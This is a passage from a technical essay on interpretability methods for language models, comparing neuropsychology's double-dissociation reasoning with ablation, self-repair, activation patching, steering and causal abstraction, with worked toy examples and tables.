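Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not entail separate modules, and the simulated networks are enough to prove it. But he denies that cognitive neuropsychology ever depended on that entailment. No science can deduce an explanatory theory from its data. In his view, researchers infer the best available explanation, and a double dissociation is one piece of evidence that can make one explanation more probable than another. The networks contribute to this inference by adding serious candidate explanations where there used to be only one.

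This account may be a little generous to past researchers. Teuber did write of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988, in a passage that Davies quotes, that people had begun to treat explanations based on separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". But the account is convincing as a description of what researchers ought to do, and it lets us calculate the strength of the evidence.

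Let $DD$ be the finding that two patients show a double dissociation, $T_1$ the theory that one system performs both tasks, and $T_2$ the theory that there are two systems. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid DD)}{P(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{P(DD \mid T_2)}{P(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

The ratio in the middle, called the likelihood ratio, is the strength of the evidence. Davies illustrates it with an imaginary brain that has just two places. If there is only one system, he supposes, a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001. If there are two, it is equally likely that both are spread over the whole brain, in which case the probability is still 0.001, or that each has its own place. With separate places, the probability is 0.1 if the patients' lesions are in different places and 0 if they are in the same place. Without any information about the lesions, these two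 possibilities are equally likely, so

$$P(DD \mid T_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.001) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0\right) = 0.0255,$$

and the likelihood ratio is 25.5. If a scan shows that the lesions are in different places, it rises to 50.5. So Teuber's original requirement does add something. But this depends on a version of universality. If the two systems could just as well have swapped places from one patient to the other, knowing about the lesions would not help, and the ratio would stay at 25.5.

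The numbers are invented, and even a ratio of 25.5 may not be enough to decide between the theories. If other evidence had already made the one-system theory a hundred times as probable as its rival, it would still be about four times as probable afterwards.

Plunkett and Bandelow's network supplies a real figure for the denominator. If someone picks two of its damaged copies at random, the probability that they form a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs is

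$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}.$$

Almost any two-system theory would do well against such a small number. But neuropsychologists search for striking cases, often for years, rather than picking two patients at random. In a search through 1,000 damaged copies of this network, the probability of finding at least one of each kind is about 7%. The likelihood ratio could therefore be at most about 14, even if two separate systems made finding both kinds certain. The 7% figure is very uncertain because it relies on a single copy with the rare pattern. Still, how strong the evidence from a double dissociation is clearly depends on how many patients researchers examined before finding it, which case reports seldom include.

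Counting how often each pattern occurs in an unselected group would give better evidence than finding one pair. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a single system tends to produce one pattern far more often than the other, while the two-system theory does not require such an imbalance.

The strength of the evidence from a double dissociation also depends on which theories are being compared. A double dissociation with crossing scores is strong evidence against one system with one resource. It does little to distinguish two fully separate systems from Chater's alternatives, in which the tasks share nearly everything or differ only in their backup strategies, because these theories predict the same pattern about equally well. Researchers need other evidence to decide among them, such as whether the deficit fades with practice, as it did in the LIP experiments, or whether partial damage to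 one component slightly affects both tasks.

Patterns that a theory rules out are more informative. Chater has doubts about double dissociations, but he agrees that even a single dissociation can strongly constrain theories if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. He mentions phonological dyslexia, which some network models of reading have difficulty reproducing. KF's case was also of this kind, and it gave researchers a strong reason to abandon the model in which every new memory passes through the short-term store for spoken material, because no difference in difficulty between the tests could have reconciled that model with the results. The case was much less informative about what the store normally does, and it could not rule out that KF had learned to manage without it.

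## What removing a feature shows about its role

Ablating part of a network resembles Lashley's lesion experiments on rats, but with far better instruments. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) traces the engineering use of "ablation" to Newell, who proposed removing components from modular systems to see what each one contributed. Training doesn't guarantee that a language model has modules, so the neuropsychologists' assumptions need checking again.

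### Which assumptions carry over

Universality matters least when researchers remove features from a single language model. Neuropsychologists need it because they combine evidence from different people. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* notes that brain lesions in different patients can never be identical. A researcher with a language model can remove feature 907, record the output, put the feature back, and then remove feature 12 from the same model on the same prompt. The intact model provides an exact baseline for every lesion. Researchers need to assume universality only when they apply the result to a different model.

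Ablation violates subtractivity, the assumption that a lesion only removes something, because it always inserts one signal as it removes another. Later layers compute with whatever value replaces the feature, even if that value is zero. However, the model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can't grow new components or relearn a task between tests, whereas the bias of Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys weakened from one session to the next.

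Locality is the most doubtful of the three. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and all later layers compute from that sum. When a researcher removes something early in the network, the later layers receive a different input and usually produce a different output, even though their weights are intact. The size of this effect has to be measured, and in language models it is often large.

### What to put in the feature's place

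*Zero ablation* sets an activation to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on an unrelated input.

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 12 in training, and later layers use its distance from 10. Zero ablation sets that distance to 10, five times the largest value in training, so it sends later layers an extreme signal instead of silencing the neuron. Mean ablation sets the activation to about 10, which removes the information but keeps the activation at its usual level. But if another neuron is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, a value it never takes. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, so the value is always one the neuron takes. However, this value may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run, and it brings in information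 about the other input. The results are also noisy, so researchers have to average over many replacements.

Removing a feature can put the model into an off-distribution state. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the activations after an ablation may be ones that no input could produce, and that training never prepared the model for them. A drop in accuracy may then come from this unusual state rather than from the loss of the feature.

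The choice among zero, mean and resample ablation matters less for most SAE features than for neurons. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, with an average strength of 5 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.005, and its value on a random token is nearly always zero. The three ablations are then almost the same edit, and zero is an ordinary value for the feature. The edit can still produce an unnatural combination of feature values. For example, a model may never normally reach a state in which "Golden Gate Bridge" is strongly active and every feature for bridges in general is inactive.

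### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE reproduces an activation only approximately, which creates another way to damage the model by accident. Let $e = h - (b + Dz)$ be the part of the activation $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A researcher who wants to change the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$ could give the model the new reconstruction, $b + Dz'$. But this also deletes $e$. The editing formula from Lamsiyah and colleagues avoids the problem, because it amounts to adding the error back:

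$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

For example, let $h = (5, 2, 1)$, where one feature accounts for the 5, another for the 2, and the SAE misses the 1. Removing the second feature with the formula gives $(5, 0, 1)$, while using the bare reconstruction gives $(5, 0, 0)$. If the model's answer depends only on the third number, the bare reconstruction changes the answer, and the researcher wrongly attributes the change to the second feature. This is a practical risk because the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

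A simple check is to make a *null edit*, which sets $z' = z$. The formula then gives $h' = h$, so the output can't change. With the bare reconstruction, the output may change even though the researcher has edited nothing.

As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, keeping the error doesn't make the edited state a natural one. It also preserves any information about the concept that the SAE failed to capture. Other features may hold more of this information, because SAEs sometimes split a concept among several features or let a specialised feature carry part of a broader one's meaning. For example, a forgery feature might indicate that a text involves deception while the general "deception" feature is inactive. Removing the general feature would then leave much of the model's information about deception intact.

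### When either of two features is enough

Suppose a model makes a false statement whenever at least one of two features, P and Q, is active. A third feature, R, is active on the same inputs, but no later layer uses it. With each feature either on (1) or off (0), the output is

$$y = \max(a_P, a_Q).$$

On an input that activates all three, ablation gives these results:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
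| Nothing | 1 |
| P | 1 |
| Q | 1 |
| R | 1 |
| P and R | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 |

If features P and Q are each sufficient to make a model produce a false statement, the model will still produce it when only one of them is removed, but not when both are. Someone who tests one feature at a time will therefore find no difference between P and a feature R that does nothing.

Removing features in pairs can reveal when one backs up another, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 300 features are active on a token, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Researchers therefore need some idea of which features might back each other up, for example because they have similar labels or effects. They can also remove a large group at once and see whether accuracy falls, although larger edits are more likely to produce an off-distribution state.

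Removal can also mislead in the opposite case, where the output requires both P and Q. Removing either one eliminates the whole output, so adding the two losses would attribute 200% of the output to the pair.

### Self-repair

In the example above, P and Q do the same job all along, but a network's later parts can also change what they do after an ablation. Researchers detect this by comparing a component's total and direct effects. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies the interventionist account of causation to language models. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. An ordinary ablation doesn't keep everything else fixed, so it measures the *total effect*. The *direct effect* is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit when all other components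 are held at their original values.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. We might expect the opposite, since removing a layer should also harm later layers that build on it. They tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts from the same collection. When they did this to an attention layer (which moves information between tokens), another attention layer further on often contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally push down the most likely answer also pushed less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32,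 the direct effect of the ablated layer predicted 92% of the variation in how strongly later layers compensated.

This model was trained without *dropout*, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing backups. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network does better if it has backups.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a null result is hard to interpret. A component normally passes on its input $u$, so $x = u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. There are two simple ways in which setting $x$ to zero could leave $y$ unchanged:

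$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

Ablating the component gives the same result under erasure and self-repair. With erasure, $y$ is always zero, so the component has no net influence. With self-repair, $y$ is always $u$, and the component supplies all of it on every ordinary run.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing individual attention heads, the smaller units of an attention layer. They measured self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded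 the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

Some of this repair happens without any other component taking over the removed component's function. For example, a head might add 1 to a logit and cause a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Another source is purely arithmetical. Before computing its logits, a model divides the final activation by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the activation's length. If no other component changes, removing a head changes the correct token's logit by

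$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S'$ is the scaling factor after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in scale is enough to hide more than half of the head's contribution.

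By a rough measure, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head that shows the effect well, looking at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 100% of these tokens after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

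More recent work suggests that later layers counteract earlier ones even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. In OLMo 7B, one of these models, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%, so the model learned it.

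Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of a layer's contribution reached the next layer. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added something similar, especially early in the network. They caution that such extreme edits create states that don't occur in normal use, and that the compensation after removal may have a separate cause. They also found that the next layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others. A feature could therefore have an accurate label even if the next layer is about to delete it, in which case ablating it would have little effect.

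Because of self-repair, the loss after an ablation is a poor measure of how much a component normally contributes. Ablation is still useful because the repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so these should still stand out even if self-repair shrinks their measured effects. The evidence comes from whole layers and attention heads, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether self-repair also happens with features.

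### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

A large study from August 2026 comes closest to repeating the neuropsychologists' programme on language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that neuroscientists each associate with a different network in the human brain.

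Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers score each neuron $i$ by

$$\left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each version and $L$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the alternative. The second factor is the rate at which this gap grows as the neuron's activation increases. If a neuron's activation is 4 on one version and 1 on the other, and the rate is 0.2, its score is 0.6. This estimates how much the gap would shrink if the neuron took its value from the other version. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

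The neuron lists for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and those for two tasks in different domains by 3.0%, where overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either list. Each list therefore shares roughly 23% of its neurons with a list from the same domain and 6% with one from another domain. Two random lists of this length would share about 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate.

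The researchers then tested the lists by intervening on the model. They took the neurons selected for one task, ran the model on a different task, and gave those neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they belonged to different domains.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
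|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. All six models showed the overall pattern.

This edit, which Han and colleagues call counterfactual ablation, is a form of patching, and it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one model, they also tried ordinary ablation. Patching the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to their mean lowered scores by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. The losses in other domains were 2.7, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. The effect is therefore specific to formal tasks under all three edits, but its size depends on the edit. Patching the selected neurons makes the model answer wrongly much more often than removing them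 does. That could be because other neurons take over when these are removed, or because other neurons also carry the right answer and are enough to produce it when nothing pushes the model towards a wrong one.

These results address several objections to double dissociations in brains. Replacing language neurons hurts language more than formal reasoning, and replacing formal reasoning neurons does the opposite, so a difference in difficulty alone can't explain both effects. The researchers report averages over all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks rather than a few striking cases. They also partly address a problem raised by Jonas and Kording, whose video games were a poor way to sort the parts of a chip. A clustering method that wasn't given the domains largely recovered them from the neuron overlaps, but did much less well using the similarity of the prompts' wording or meaning. GPT-2, a small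 early model that fails most of the reasoning tasks, showed a clear grouping only for language.

Chater objects that two tasks can dissociate because of a small specialised part, even when they share nearly all their machinery. This objection is harder to answer, because the scoring formula necessarily favours such parts. A neuron that helps with every kind of reasoning might have an activation of 5 on both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its score would be zero because the two activations are the same, however badly the model would do without it. The later interventions can't correct this, because they only test neurons that the formula has already selected. Even if this neuron were selected, replacing its value of 5 with 5 would have no effect.

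There is some sign that lower-scoring neurons are shared across domains. When Han and colleagues widened the selection in one model from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, the loss within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the loss across domains rose from about 2 to 16.6, so the ratio between them fell from about nine to below three. The study is good evidence that the neurons that most influence a model's answer are largely different for different domains, such as grammar and arithmetic. It doesn't show whether the rest of the computation happens in four separate systems or one shared system. A better test would be to zero or mean-ablate neurons that are active on both versions of a problem, and check whether the ones that matter most for arithmetic also matter for grammar.

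### Null results, specific deficits and general deficits

Hütten and colleagues found an example of each outcome in DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture and names them. They set portions of its attention weights to zero, using 100 random selections for each amount. Removing half the self-attention weights from the decoder, the part that produces the boxes, had hardly any effect. Removing half the weights that connect the decoder to the processed image lowered the score for box position by 26 points, and the naming score fell noticeably only at this level, the highest tested. Removing half the self-attention weights from the encoder, which processes the image, lowered the position score by 39 points and the naming score by 29.

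The null result is evidence that the trained network can do this task without most of what those decoder weights contribute. It doesn't show that the weights contribute nothing on an ordinary run, since other parts may compensate for their loss. Measuring direct effects and jointly removing likely backups can make compensation a less plausible explanation. It also helps to show that the ablation works at all. Katz and colleagues could show this for LIP because the same injections changed the monkeys' choices in another task. For a feature, researchers can look for a prompt on which the same edit changes the output. They should also record logits, because a contribution can shrink considerably before any answer changes.

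The damage to box position does not by itself show that those weights are for locating objects. Position also suffered more than naming in the encoder experiment, and when the researchers removed the learned queries that the decoder starts from. Position may be the more fragile measure, which would make the apparently specific deficit a resource artefact. Finding a part whose removal damages naming more than position would rule out that explanation. So a specific deficit supports the claim that a part contributes more to one task than to another only if the tasks are about equally fragile, or if another lesion produces the opposite pattern.

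A general deficit could mean that many tasks need the removed part, or just that the edit disrupted the whole model. In DETR, removing the same share of weights from the decoder's self-attention had almost no effect, so the amount removed doesn't by itself explain the encoder's importance. For SAE features, the corresponding control is a matched random set like those Hoang and colleagues used. With 20 such sets, a selected set no different from the random ones would have the largest effect of all 21 about 5% of the time. Han and colleagues report no random control of this kind. Their cross-domain tests partly make up for this, since removing equally long lists of influential neurons did little damage in other domains, but those neurons may also have been less active on the other domains' tasks.

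Researchers also need to test tasks that the feature should not affect, and their choice of tasks shapes the conclusion. Suppose they remove a "deception" feature and get these invented results:

| Removed | False claims in a bluffing game | Correct answers about what a character believes | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| "Deception" feature | 20% | 50% | 89% |
| Matched random feature, average of 20 | 58% | 84% | 89% |

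The random features rule out general damage from an edit of this size, and the sums show that the model still works. If the researchers had tested only the bluffing game and the sums, they would probably have reported that the feature is specific to deception. The middle column suggests instead that it helps the model keep track of what others believe. Closely related tasks are needed to identify which ability a deficit affects, because unrelated tasks can show only that the deficit is specific.

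## What patching and steering show

Ablation shows how a model behaves without a feature but reveals little about what information the feature carried. Patching can reveal more, because it replaces an activation with its value from another input, which the researcher has chosen to differ in one known respect. Steering pushes the activation in a chosen direction without using a second input. Researchers who claim that a model "uses" a feature usually rely on patching or steering, but either can succeed with a feature that the model doesn't use.

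### Moving Paris into a prompt about Tokyo

Take the prompts "The city of Paris is in the country of" and "The city of Tokyo is in the country of". A patching experiment on this pair goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the Paris prompt, the *clean* run, and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Tokyo prompt, the *corrupted* run, and record how strongly it prefers "France" to "Japan".
3. Run the Tokyo prompt again, but replace the activation at one chosen place with the activation stored from the Paris run.
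4. Measure how far the preference has moved towards "France".

The usual measure of preference is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Japan", which we can call $D$. The result is then often given as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

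*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. Here only the city differs, so any effect must come from information about the city. But as with Han and colleagues' pairs of sums, patching can't detect a feature that has the same activation in both runs, such as one representing that the question is about a country.

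The location of the patch also matters. Replacing the city's activation before the first layer has the same effect as putting "Paris" in the prompt, so the answer "France" is expected. Researchers therefore repeat the patch at every layer and token to trace where the information travels. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the name that appears only once. Patching at that name's token affected the answer at layers throughout the network, but patching at the last token affected it only in the final layers, where the model has to produce the name.

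### Restoring and corrupting

The steps above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call *denoising*. The reverse, *noising*, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two test different things. Denoising tests whether the Paris activation at this place is sufficient to bring back "France" while everything else still comes from the Tokyo prompt. Noising tests whether the Paris activation is necessary, by checking if the model still answers "France" when only this activation comes from the Tokyo prompt.

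The answers can differ. Suppose the output depends on two features, P and Q, that are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted one.

| | Restore P alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt P alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either P or Q is enough | Answer returns | No change |
| Both P and Q are needed | No change | Answer disappears |

A researcher who only restores will miss features that work together, and one who only corrupts will miss features that back each other up.

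Even a sufficient part may be a small piece of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". An attention head passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Corrupting any of these parts breaks the circuit, so noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, lets users choose noising to find components that must stay intact or denoising to find components that can flip a verdict on their own.

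Munigety's study shows how much the results for components and for features can differ. Patching attention heads one at a time identified the same heads that earlier researchers had described as copying the name. Munigety then trained an SAE on the same model and found features that responded strongly to particular names. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But with fifteen such features ablated together, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. The fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so a lot of information about the name could have remained elsewhere.

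When Munigety changed the names, the surrounding words or the form of the sentence, the features' effects also weakened substantially, even where the features still fired as before. By contrast, the strongest attention head kept nearly all its effect when the sentences took a new form, as its recovery score only fell from 1.02 to 0.96. A feature's label can therefore stay accurate on new text while the feature's causal role changes. This evidence comes from one small model on one narrow task, though it helps that several groups had already studied the mechanism.

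### A patch that works by an unused route

Patching a whole layer or attention head is a blunt instrument, since each carries many kinds of information. Researchers who want to test a single feature patch along one direction instead. With a direction $v$ of length 1, the Tokyo activation becomes

$$h' = h_{\text{Tokyo}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{Paris}} - v \cdot h_{\text{Tokyo}}\big)\,v.$$

This gives the activation its Paris value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ as it was.

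*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can mislead. Its example is a tiny network with three units, here called $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose output is $y = 2b + c$. Let $y = 0$ mean "Japan" and $1$ mean "France".

- Unit $a$ is 1 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo, but the output doesn't depend on it.
- Unit $b$ drives the output, but it is 0 for both cities.
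- Unit $c$ is 1 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo, and it supplies the answer on every ordinary run.

We can also patch along the diagonal between $a$ and $b$, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The Paris activation, $(1, 0, 1)$, has a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the Tokyo activation has a value of 0. The patch therefore adds $v/\sqrt{2} = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ to the Tokyo activation. This changes units $a$ and $b$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, although their values for Paris are $(1, 0)$.

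| What the researcher patches | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The diagonal of $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ in full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal patch produces exactly the output for Paris. It reads the difference between the cities from $a$, which does not affect the output, and writes half of it into $b$, which is normally inactive. It bypasses the model's own route, which runs through $c$. An SAE feature could easily point along this diagonal. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe of a similar example that an encoder that reads $a + b$ would track the contrast between the inputs. The feature's label would be accurate and its patch would work, but the network would not use the feature to tell Paris from Tokyo.

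The relevant difference is that $c$ affects the output through a value it takes when the model reads about Paris, whereas $b$ affects it through a value, 0.5, that no ordinary input gives it. The off-distribution state doesn't explain the difference, because patching $c$ alone gives $(0, 0, 1)$, which no ordinary input produces either.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Their hypothesis was that the direction carries the order of the names. They searched in a feed-forward layer and in the running sum of the layers' outputs. Earlier researchers had found that this feed-forward layer contributes little to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running sum, so at least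 three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on anything later, and many directions like $a$ can exist there.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. Above 100%, the preference reverses.

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
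| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running sum, all three patches have about the same effect. In the feed-forward layer, the effect mostly disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire layer slightly helps the model. That matches the toy network, where patching $a$ and $b$ in full does nothing. The researchers trained the direction on one set of names, objects and sentence patterns and tested it on another, so success on new examples did not rule out the error. They could still find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

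### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the patch reveals a fact about how the network represents information, and that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations.

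Their main example is unit $c$ in the same toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. Unit $c$ is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, and its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. If the network's input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching along $c$ gives an output of 5, but patching along the connected part gives only 1.8. By this test, $c$ is an illusion too.

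The formula for a patch requires a direction of length 1, but this calculation uses the connected part without rescaling it. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make matters worse, but it produces the full effect. The rescaled direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives $1 + \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \times \sqrt{5} = 5$, so $c$ passes the test. The diagonal also passes, because in a network with a single output the connected part of every direction lies along the output weights. The reply is therefore partly right, since the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this example, though it does in GPT-2, where the connected part has hundreds of dimensions.

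Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch could remove half of a preference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which would make no practical difference. In GPT-2, however, the initial preference was about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of roughly 6.5 to 1. That is a considerable effect for one direction in a layer that the model seems not to need. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training only had to find a direction that produced the other prompt's answer.

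The remaining dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Makelov and colleagues concede that their layer could contain two real signals that always cancel out, and that a patch along one direction would uncover them. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would count such hidden structure as a discovery either way. But a route that ordinary inputs never activate doesn't explain what a feature does when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the running sum, where information has fewer ways around the patch, and checking them by more than their effect on the output.

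### Steering as a means of control

Steering has a simpler form of the same weakness, because it doesn't even require the direction to differ between inputs. In the toy network, adding 0.5 to $b$ turns "Japan" into "France", and so does adding 1 to $c$. The two experiments look equally successful, even though, of the two, only $c$ plays a role in how the network normally answers.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a steering experiment establishes a "control handle". If the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activation and the output changes steadily with $\alpha$, then $v$ is a means of changing the output. Saying that the model represents honesty along $v$ further claims that $v$ corresponds to a variable the model's own computation uses. The direction might instead mix several concepts, or be one of many that would work. To support the further claim, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence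 that steering along $v$ works on other kinds of text, affects little else, and combines with the rest of the computation as the claim implies.

Another useful check is whether the feature is active on ordinary inputs. If a "deception" feature is almost inactive whenever the model makes false statements, amplifying it may cause lies even though it doesn't explain the false statements the model ordinarily makes. If the feature is active when the model makes false statements, removing it should make a difference, unless a backup mechanism produces the same behavior. Neither result is decisive alone, but together they would distinguish $b$ from $c$.

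One method for editing facts changes a layer's weights so that the model says, for instance, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Earlier researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers where the fact apparently isn't stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, the edits closely resemble an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention depends almost entirely on a disconnected part of the direction. When they removed that part, a score that reaches 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer fell below 0.001. They don't regard such an edit as a failure, since the purpose of editing is to alter the model, which is all some people want. However, the edit's success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

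### Several programs for one network

Patching can also test an account of a whole computation. The researcher writes a simple program that might describe what the network does and matches each variable in the program to a part of the network. If changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*, in which they run the network on two inputs, patch the matching part from one run into the other, and compare the network's output with the program's output after the same swap. Wu and colleagues explain that *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of swaps in which the two outputs agree. At 100%, the program is a faithful account of the network under the interventions performed.

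That last condition matters because several programs can reach 100% on one network. Suppose a network adds three numbers by keeping them in three units and summing the units in one step. One researcher thinks it adds the first two numbers and then the third, while another thinks it adds the last two and then the first. Each runs the network on 4 + 1 + 3 and swaps in their proposed intermediate sum from 2 + 7 + 5.

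| Program | Intermediate sum swapped in | Predicted output | Units after the patch | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two, then the third | 2 + 7 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | (6, 3, 3) | 12 |
| Last two, then the first | 7 + 5 = 12 | 4 + 12 = 16 | (4, 5, 7) | 16 |

The first researcher patches along the direction that weights the first two units equally. This raises both by 2, so their sum goes from 5 to 9. The second does the same with the last two units. Each program will predict every swap correctly, for any numbers, although the programs order the steps differently and the network has no such order. Wu and colleagues treat cases like this as multiple abstractions of the same network, each accurate at its own level. Either program is fine for predicting the output, but it is a mistake to present one of them as the network's only algorithm.

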